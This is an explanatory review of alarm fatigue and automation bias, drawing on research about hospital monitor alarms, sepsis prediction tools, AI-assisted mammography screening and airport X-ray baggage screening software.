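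Hospitals under-report these events, so the true number is probably higher. But the figures cover all alarm-related deaths, and not every one involved alarm fatigue, though the Joint Commission named it as the most common contributing factor. The reports show that missed alarms can kill people, but not whether deaths were more common where more alarms were false, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many lives it would save by halving its false alarms.

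### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can remove a large share of their alarms. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarises a project in a children's cardiac unit that took three and a half years to cut notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Staff maintained the ECG electrodes better, adjusted thresholds and delays, and silenced some alarms that required no action. Safety events did not increase. These results do not show how quickly nurses answered the remaining alarms.

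A finding of "no increase in safety events" is weak reassurance when such events are rare. If a unit averages three a year, it will have six or more by chance in about one year in 12. A project that doubled the risk could therefore be mistaken for an unlucky year, and one that raised it by a fifth would be almost impossible to detect in a single unit.

*Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time* (Hansen, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) covers four hospitals that send alarms to nurses' mobile phones. The hospitals made emergency alarms easier to tell apart from the rest and suppressed high-priority alarms that were redundant or probably false. Response times fell by 15% to 59%, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center. Because the hospitals made both changes together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

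Training may also affect how nurses respond to alarms, which makes the effect of false alarms harder to isolate. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive-care nurses' responses before and after they began using a manual on managing alarms. Effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor, rose from 39% to 47%. The gain may have come from the instruction rather than from fewer false alarms. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses given a reminder tool responded 15% to 23% faster, although the study was not designed to measure a reduction in alarms.

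A smaller cut in alarms may make little difference. One intensive care unit changed its default alarm settings and briefly trained its staff. Alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319, but *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reports that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue among staff.

Bonafide's group found a more direct way to test responses. *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) describes how to simulate a critical alarm on a working hospital unit and time the staff's response. With this method, researchers don't have to wait for a real emergency and can present the same event before and after a change. In a report from AHRQ (2024), a US government agency for health research, the group reports that alarm notifications fell, nurses reported fewer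 delays, and staff responded faster to the simulated alarms. This is the best evidence here that removing useless alarms helps people respond to a true one, though other changes made at the same time could have contributed.

### Did staff become less watchful?

These projects give no sign that staff checked less once they had fewer alarms. One reason may be that most of the remaining alarms were still non-actionable. If the Philadelphia ward had cut its non-actionable alarms by 68% and kept every actionable one, the actionable share would have risen only from 1% to about 3%. In intensive care, it would have risen from 13% to about 32%. Even when busy, the students in Berlin didn't usually act on alarms without checking until about 70% of alarms were true.

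A nurse who answers an alarm usually sees the patient before treating anyone, which lets her check whether the alarm is real. If it is false, responding has normally taken a minute or two of her time. Giving a drug for an abnormal rhythm that was really an artefact in the signal would be a far more serious error. Researchers could test for this error by simulating a false alarm and observing whether staff examine the patient and the sensor before starting treatment.

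Complacency might instead appear while the monitor is silent. After a project succeeds in reducing alarms, nurses may look in less often on patients whose monitors are silent because they assume an alarm will sound if something is wrong. This would be especially risky if the hospital had reduced alarms by raising thresholds, which makes silence a less reliable sign that a patient is well. To find out, researchers would have to record how often nurses visit these patients, because alarm counts and response times don't measure this.

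### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Newer software combines many measurements from a patient's record to predict that the patient is getting worse. It is often used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Because the software uses more information than an alarm based on a single threshold, it could reduce false alarms without missing more patients, but an early and widely used version did poorly.

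*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of the stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

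A doctor would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The false-alarm rate was about 17%. With the same performance in a hospital where only 1% of patients had sepsis, about 2% of flagged patients would have it. Raising the threshold would have made each alert more likely to be correct, but the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study tested the model's predictions, so it doesn't show how doctors responded to them.

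A later trial did measure patient outcomes. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) studied software that looks for signs of concern in nurses' record-keeping, such as unusually frequent checks on a patient, and randomly chose which of 74 hospital units would receive its warnings. Across about 60,000 hospital stays, patients in units with warnings had a 36% lower risk of death but were 25% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly.

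Some of those extra transfers may have been mistaken, but the lower death rate suggests that many helped. The trial compared having the warnings with not having them, so it can't show the effect of a lower false-alarm rate. This kind of software would also be unusually vulnerable to complacency, because if nurses trusted it enough to check their patients less, they would record less of the information it needs.

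## AI reading of mammograms

A radiologist who gets a computer's warning about a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually has little to check it against except the image the computer analysed, whereas a nurse can tell whether most alarms are real by looking at the patient. If the radiologist can't rule out cancer, the woman has to come back for more tests, so acting on a false alarm means recalling her needlessly.

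In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women in Germany's programme for symptom-free women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their cases sent to a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and six had cancer, so about 85% of recalls were false alarms.

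A needless recall causes anxiety and uses up appointments. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites evidence that it also makes women more likely to delay or skip later screening. This could be a cry-wolf effect among the women themselves, although distress might explain it just as well.

AI can enter this process at several points. In the German study, PRAIM, software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. It also showed an alert, called the "safety net", when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. In the Swedish trial MASAI, according to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and the software marked suspicious areas. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, added software as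 an extra reader after the usual two and estimated that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

### How often a flag is right

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested commercial software on mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They used a threshold chosen to match the average screening radiologist. The software had a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, and 95% of its flags were correct.

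In the German programme, where screening found cancer in about 6.2 of every 1,000 women, the same rates would give about 4.3 true flags and 39 false ones per 1,000 women, for a predictive value of about 10%. This estimate is slightly too low because it leaves out cancers that screening missed. If there were another 1.8 of those per 1,000 women, the predictive value would be about 12%.

Google's software gives a similar result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested it on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services and counted cancers diagnosed over 39 months. The software had a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, and detected 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women. These figures imply about 56 false alarms per 1,000 women, so about one flag in seven was correct.

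The PRAIM alert had a stricter threshold, and the software triggered it for only 1.5% of examinations. But radiologists saw it only after judging the images normal. They had already picked out many of the obvious cancers by then, which lowered the base rate among the remaining cases. Of the 2,233 alerts radiologists saw, 204 (9%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The predictive value may be higher, since some women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may also have had cancer.

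### Older computer marks

In 1998, regulators approved the first *computer-aided detection* software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software gave false alarms in 82% of cancer-free cases. At the German cancer rate, fewer than 1% of the women whose images it marked would have cancer.

With the marks, the 19 radiologists in that study found 42% of cancers instead of 32%, but they also wrongly recalled 24% of cancer-free cases instead of 17%. All 19 recalled more cases. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes another study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Even so, the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. When software produces enough false marks, people can dismiss nearly all of them and still make many more mistakes.

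PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and a quarter of the alerts led to a recall. These recalls amounted to about two per 1,000 women, of which 1.3 were needless. Radiologists acted on a much larger share of these alerts than of the older software's marks, yet the alerts led to far fewer extra recalls. This fits the argument that people act more readily on alarms that are more often true, and shows how total mistakes can still fall. The comparison is rough because the older study counted marks while PRAIM counted examinations, and the two kinds of software differ in much besides their false-alarm rates.

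### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

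The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. But a wrong rating can be too high or too low, so these figures combine false alarms with false reassurance. Real screening software might also make errors on different kinds of images than the ones the researchers chose.

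AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues changed 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category. The six radiologists weren't told this, and they followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. When they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the software, they followed it about half as often. The heatmap sessions came last, so practice may have helped. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original analysis, they could also have exposed the altered ratings in a way they wouldn't expose a genuine error.

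In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real software errors and separated false alarms from misses. They asked ten readers from Britain's screening programme to assess 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked the images of 14 healthy women.

When the software missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The software also falsely marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women, but the median reader wrongly flagged fewer of these women with AI (61%) than without it (79%).

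One reason may be that the software displayed a score out of 100 with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who already thought the image looked suspicious. The high error rate without AI also shows that the images the software got wrong were hard for people too, so readers' own judgment was a poor check on it.

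Al-Bazzaz and colleagues similarly found that their software reduced the share of healthy women recalled from 33% to 14%, but also reduced the share of cancers detected from 81% to 75%. Radiologists changed individual readings from "suspicious" to "normal" 168 times, and 57 of those changes were mistakes. They changed readings from "normal" to "suspicious" only six times, and five of those changes were correct. In a sample where half the women had cancer, the radiologists had become much readier to recall women than they would be in ordinary screening, and the software moved their threshold back towards its own stricter one.

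False alarms can still mislead less experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested readers on brain scans in which the software had wrongly reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so the difference between the groups is uncertain, but it is consistent with the effect of experience that Dratsch and colleagues found.

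### Rare cancers and what people are told

Cancers were far more common in these reader experiments than they would be in a screening programme. In 2017, Kunar and colleagues studied computer marks in a laboratory search where cancers were rare. According to Patterson and Kunar, this research shows that correct marks help people find cancers, but when the software fails to mark a cancer, people are more likely to miss it than if they had no marks. Wrong marks also lead people to report cancers that aren't there.

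Patterson and Kunar tested whether this would still happen if the software gave a written message instead of marking the image. About 150 people without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. A message warned of cancer on 20 of those 30 and on 90 of the 270 without cancer. The warnings therefore had a false-alarm rate of 33% and a predictive value of 18%.

People wrongly reported cancer more often when they saw the warning. The warning appeared on 110 of the 300 images, but people reported cancer in only about 50 on average, so they still rejected most of the warnings. They missed more cancers when the software also displayed a message on all the other images that cancer was absent or unlikely. A "no cancer" message seems to discourage searching more than no message does.

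The Dratsch, Pesapane and Taib experiments each used a single set of software errors, so they can't show whether people would have responded differently to a lower false-alarm rate. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) came closer by changing what people were told about the software. Telling them about its drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning and clearer instructions reduced their dependence on it, and a third experiment with rarer cancers gave a similar result. People's beliefs about an alarm's reliability can therefore change how they use it, even if its actual error rates stay the same.

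### Results from whole programmes

AI has had much better results in large screening studies than in the experiments with wrong advice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancers* are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that the readers missed and some that grew quickly afterwards.

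The table's PRAIM results are statistically adjusted. For MASAI, the interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the false-alarm rates are based on figures from epocrates, a medical reference service.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
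| PRAIM: recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PRAIM: needless recalls per 1,000 women | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| MASAI: interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| MASAI: share of cancer-free women recalled | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In MASAI, screening with AI also found a significantly larger share of cancers than ordinary reading, which found 73.8%. The difference in interval cancers was only about 11 women, so it is better evidence that AI did no harm than that it prevented these cancers. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier MASAI results, in which screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%.

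PRAIM's evidence is weaker because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this statistically, and before the correction the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 versus 38.4). The study also had no interval-cancer results yet, and the software's maker took part in the research.

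More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. Treating one of those is like responding to a hospital alarm that was true but needed no action, except that the treatment can involve surgery.

### How bias and better results can coexist

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software flags 69 of them, as it did in the Al-Bazzaz study. If a radiologist's hit rate on the other 31 fell from 71% to 39%, as in the Taib experiment, she would find about 12 of those cancers instead of 22. To make up for this, she would have to find ten more of the 69 flagged cancers than she would without the software, for example 62 instead of 52.

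With a better system that flagged 90 of the 100 cancers, the same bias would make the radiologist miss only about three cancers she would otherwise have found, and she would need to find only three or four more among the 90 to make up for them. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall even if its radiologists are badly misled whenever the software misses one. But some women would still go undiagnosed even though the radiologists would have found their cancers without the software.

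False alarms can also have a small effect on the programme's totals. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,029 alerts that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. They accepted 873 of these at first, and 337, about one in six, led to a recall. Yet even if radiologists had recalled every woman with a false alert, these alerts would have caused only about eight needless recalls per 1,000 women, compared with roughly 31 from all sources.

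Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. The other 1,885 recalls were needless, more than five times as many as the alerts caused. Some of these radiologists hadn't seen the tag, because often only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall women whose examinations are tagged as normal.

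If nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, recalls would have been an estimated 15% lower than in ordinary screening, and detection would still have been about 17% higher. These estimates can't include any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

### Vigilance over years

Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. They had good reason to read the tagged examinations faster, because they found only one cancer in about 7,700 of them. Some of the difference is probably also because the tagged images were easier to read. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference the tag itself caused.

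At PRAIM's rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations tagged as normal each year would find a cancer among them only about once every 18 months. If she began to check them too little, she would have few chances to notice that she was doing so. She would usually learn of a missed cancer only when it appeared between screenings, perhaps after another radiologist had diagnosed it.

PRAIM collected data for about 20 months, which Eisemann and colleagues describe as an early learning phase. MASAI followed women for longer to measure interval cancers, but it randomly assigned women rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read both groups' mammograms and became less watchful in general, they would miss more cancers in both groups, and comparing the groups could fail to show the decline.

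The software can change too. PRAIM's AI models were updated three times during the study, and Google's system needed a new threshold when researchers tried it in live use. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who is concerned that readers used to good AI might overlook a change in its performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of representative cases.

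To study whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine work over nine months. A hospital could repeat this test every year with cases that its AI had got wrong to see whether its radiologists were catching fewer of the errors over time.

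### Second readers, order and scores

A second opinion can stop many false alarms. PRAIM's consensus conferences recalled only 541 of the 1,077 women whose alerts a radiologist had accepted. But two readers who see the same AI output may make the same mistake. In MASAI, women whom the software scores as low-risk also get only one reader, so a cancer that it scores too low may get less human attention. The trial's interval-cancer results suggest that this did not cause many missed cancers.

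Panels can also trust AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, in which software and two radiologists read the same mammograms. Panels recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of women flagged by the software alone, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. Panels may have recalled only the software's most convincing cases, which would raise the 22% figure. But even among all flagged women, recalled or not, 1.0% of those flagged by the software alone were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 0.5% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

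Another safeguard is to make radiologists record their own judgement before they see the AI result. The US Food and Drug Administration required this for the older computer marks, and Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory evidence that this order works best. In Pesapane's experiment, however, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after their own reading (34% of cases) as when they saw it first (36%).

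In PRAIM, the software showed its alert only after a radiologist had judged the images normal, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits automation bias. But the radiologist could see the software's "normal" tag in the list of examinations before opening the images. Delaying the alert therefore gave some protection against false alarms but none against false reassurance, which did more harm than false alarms in Taib's experiment.

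In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output as another safeguard. But a score is not necessarily a probability. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. To convert scores into probabilities, a programme would have to find out what proportion of its own women with each score had cancer, and repeat the calculation when the software or the population changed.

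Vaguer wording does not replace a real probability. When Patterson and Kunar changed the message from "cancer present" to "cancer likely", people didn't make fewer false reports of cancer. People missed the fewest cancers when the message was "cancer present" and appeared only on images that the software classified as suspicious.

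## Baggage screening at airports

Airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of passengers' bags. A radiologist can expect a few cancers in every thousand women screened, but an airport screener may never see a real bomb. If one bag in ten million held a bomb, a screener who inspected 100,000 bags a year would see one every 100 years on average.

Modern machines show each bag from two angles. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) say in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that many airports allow 15 seconds per image. In that time the screener either clears the bag or sends it to a *secondary search*, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. A complete homemade bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and screeners learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive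 is much harder to spot because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for pictures of tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that an image contained no tool when tools were rare. In 2007, Wolfe's group repeated the test with realistic X-rays of bags. People missed 20% of targets when half the bags held one and 46% when only 2% did.

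Professional training doesn't stop people from missing more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found this effect in American security officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers inspected five sets of bags, and threats were rare in every set but the fourth. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may explain part of the gain.

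The effect can be much larger for extremely rare items. Players of the mobile game Airport Scanner found only 27% of the rarest items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The researchers could measure this because the game gave them data from about 200 million trials.

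People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In Peltier and Becker (2017), *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the students who searched longest before deciding an image had no target were usually the best at finding rare targets.

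Hasty button presses can't easily explain all the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, cites an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People more often reported targets that weren't there, but they didn't answer "target present" any faster. They needed less evidence to report a target, the opposite of the shift seen when targets are rare.

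Some of this adjustment is sensible. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a searcher with a d′ of 3 trying to make as few errors as possible would miss about 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and 51% when 1% do. The volunteers in 2005 missed 30%, so they may have adjusted less than that searcher would. But minimising errors is the wrong goal at an airport, because it treats a missed bomb as no worse than a needless bag search.

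The low-prevalence effect differs from complacency about an alarm, because the people in these experiments had no alarm to trust and were adjusting to how rare the targets were. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's attention drifts more often when they rarely find anything. A screener's attention might drift in the same way when the software seldom marks a bag. If so, better software alone wouldn't solve the problem, because real threats would be just as rare.

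### Software that marks explosives

Automated explosives detection draws a red frame around any area of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material. Some countries let the screener decide whether a marked bag needs a search, while others send every marked bag to secondary search, according to *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) from CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on airport security. Researchers connected with CASRA carried out most of the studies below.

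Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared screening without software with two ways of using software that marks bags. Either every marked bag was sent to search, or screeners judged the marks themselves. Sending every marked bag to search gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms overall. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the software when they judged its marks themselves.

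Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger then tested 122 screeners in 2020 to see how the software's error rates affected them. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) gives the results for three simulated systems. The first resembled systems in use at airports. The second had lower hit and false-alarm rates. The third simulated the first system switched on for only a quarter of the bags.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value | Share of marks followed |
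|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms, more misses | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical system, used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Compliance followed the predictive value (the share of marks that were true) rather than the false-alarm rate. Switching the typical system off for three-quarters of the bags cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, but its predictive value stayed the same and compliance hardly changed. The hospital studies did not settle whether people react to the number of false alarms or to the share of alarms that are false. Here the share seems to have mattered more, at least over a single test session.

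Some of the rise in compliance from 28% to 48% came from the larger share of true marks, which screeners followed more often than false ones. For example, if they had followed 70% of true marks and 10% of false ones with both systems, overall compliance would still have risen from 28% to 40%.

Screeners sent a similar share of harmless bags to search with all three systems, even though some made fewer false marks, and only slightly more than without software. If the false marks caused that small increase, each one was about four times as likely to cause a needless search when the false-alarm rate was 5%. This fits the claim that people act on a larger share of false alarms when there are fewer of them. But it was also true of the system whose marks were right only 30% of the time, so greater trust can't fully explain it. Screeners may have aimed to send about the same number of bags to search,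 however many marks they saw.

The screeners' results depended heavily on whether they could recognise the threat themselves. With the typical system, they ignored about half of the true marks on bare explosives, which CASRA calls a strong cry-wolf effect. But they found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every system, including the one that marked only 21% of targets. Even if they found every bomb that system marked, they must have found at least 73% of the bombs it didn't mark.

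Judging from the predictive values, 8% or 9% of the images in the test contained explosives. At a checkpoint, the share is only about 1% or 2%, even counting artificial threats and covert tests, so at most about 8% of the typical system's marks would be correct. If only real bombs counted, and one bag in ten million held one, the system would make about 2.3 million false marks for each correct one. Screeners at work could therefore have good reason to follow even fewer marks than they did in the test.

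### Bombs hidden in electronics

Airports with this software can let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. Huegli and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 98 screeners, who each inspected 384 images. Every threat was inside an electronic device. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so 26% of its marks were correct. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays, another saw them inside packed bags, and a third saw them in separate trays without the software.

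| Screeners' responses with the software | Device in a separate tray | Device inside a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a true mark | 58% | 46% |
| Followed a false mark | 13% | 8% |
| Missed an unmarked bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Cleared a harmless unmarked image | 91% | 97% |

With separate trays, screeners found about 54% of the bombs, more than the group without software but fewer than the 75% that the software marked. With packed bags, they found only about 39%. They distinguished true marks from false ones quite well, but their own judgement still led them to let through many bombs that the software had marked.

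Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners missed unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the software. That may be partly right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The group without software must have missed more than 46% of the bombs in trays, so the 60% miss rate for unmarked ones could be largely due to how hard they were to see. No group searched packed bags without software, so the 82% figure has no direct comparison.

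The low-prevalence effect could also have contributed. Bombs appeared in 26% of the marked images but only 1.2% of the unmarked ones. Screeners who noticed this would have reason to search unmarked images less thoroughly for bombs, even if they never considered whether the software was trustworthy. Any software that sorts bags well has this side effect, because it makes bombs rarer among unmarked bags.

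### Marks in the wrong place

A false mark can also draw attention away from a real threat elsewhere in the bag. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners searched 534 images with software that marked 48 of 64 bombs and made 32 wrong marks. One group saw wrong marks only on harmless bags, and another saw them only on bags that held a gun or knife in a different place. A third group saw both kinds.

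Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when some of the false alarms were on bags that contained weapons. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a false alarm may lead screeners to stop searching before they find the real threat. A screener could therefore correctly reject a false alarm about a bomb and still miss a knife because of it. Counting the bags sent to search would not reveal this harm.

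Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs in all three groups, so they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. They also followed correct marks far more often than wrong ones. Huegli and colleagues see this as evidence against complacency, and argue that people can't become complacent about software when only 48 of its 80 marks are right. The Berlin students likewise kept checking most alarms when a similar share were correct, unless they were very busy. But 12% of the images in the screeners' experiment contained bombs, so they had much more practice at finding them than they would get at work.

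According to CASRA, explosives detection is standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin bags, and software that recognises the shapes of guns and knives is becoming available. Such software could mark a knife as well as a harmless object, which might reduce the harm from misplaced marks. It would also give screeners less reason to search unmarked bags, because the software would then cover all the main threats.

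### Taking the decision away from the screener

Hättenschwiler's and Huegli's groups both recommend sending every marked bag to secondary search. In the 2022 experiment, this would have caught about 80% of the bombs in packed bags instead of 39%, provided that the search always found the bomb and screeners treated unmarked bags as before. Under this rule, staff search every falsely marked bag, so halving the number of false marks halves the number of needless searches those marks cause.

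The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* notes that false alarms add greatly to the cost of screening because staff have to inspect every falsely flagged suitcase by hand. For cabin bags, CASRA cites simulations in which a checkpoint could search every flagged bag without extra staff if the false-alarm rate were about 5%. Manufacturers and airports expected new scanners that produce three-dimensional images to get below that rate.

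Whether these searches are worthwhile depends on how rare bombs are, which nobody can measure precisely. Suppose software has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and each search costs $5. If one bag in ten million contains a bomb, the airport spends about $3 million on needless searches for every bomb the software flags. Preventing the loss of an airliner is clearly worth that. If only one bag in a billion contains a bomb, the airport spends about $310 million, which is less clearly worthwhile. These figures leave out the attacks that the searches deter.

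The person who searches the bags would also rarely find a bomb. In the first case, she would open about 625,000 harmless bags for each bomb, so she too might stop looking carefully. A chemical test for explosive traces is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on her attention in the same way, and it probably makes different errors from the X-ray software.

### Inserting artificial threats

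*Threat image projection* makes threats seem more common by adding a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the screen immediately shows that it was artificial. Many countries require airports to use the system, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Managers also use the results to monitor screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

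CASRA estimates that these insertions raise the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, which is far above the natural rate but still low. In the 2007 experiment, people missed 46% of targets when 2% of the bags held one. A much higher share would reduce misses further, but screeners would spend more of their time on fake threats.

Researchers have tried many other remedies, with little success. Becker and colleagues list forcing people to wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. None of these removed the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group had more success with short bursts of frequent targets followed by feedback. But Peltier and Becker point out that the bursts also increased false alarms, so people had mostly become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one.

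The 2026 experiments were more encouraging. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and one in ten ordinary images contained a T. Becker and colleagues added 50 images with feedback. Some students saw these in one burst, and half contained a T, while others saw them scattered through the task, and all contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the additions, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

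Later experiments in the series examined why this worked. Eye tracking showed that the scattered targets drew people's gaze towards similar-looking objects, without making them inspect more objects or accept weaker evidence. The benefit seemed to come from making the target appear more common rather than from the feedback. When people searched for both a T and an O, the scattered targets helped most with whichever letter appeared more often among them.

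If the same is true at airports, the choice of artificial threats matters a great deal. A collection full of handguns might do little to help screeners find bare explosives. The evidence on other kinds of search is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

Another objection is that screeners may learn to recognise the inserted images. The computer draws on a limited collection, and a picture added to an X-ray may not blend with the surrounding objects as a real item would. Each time screeners report an inserted image, they also learn that it was artificial. They could become very good at spotting insertions without getting better at spotting real weapons, and their monthly scores would overstate how safe the checkpoint was. Becker's eye-tracking result makes this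 more plausible, since people might look for features that only the artificial images have.

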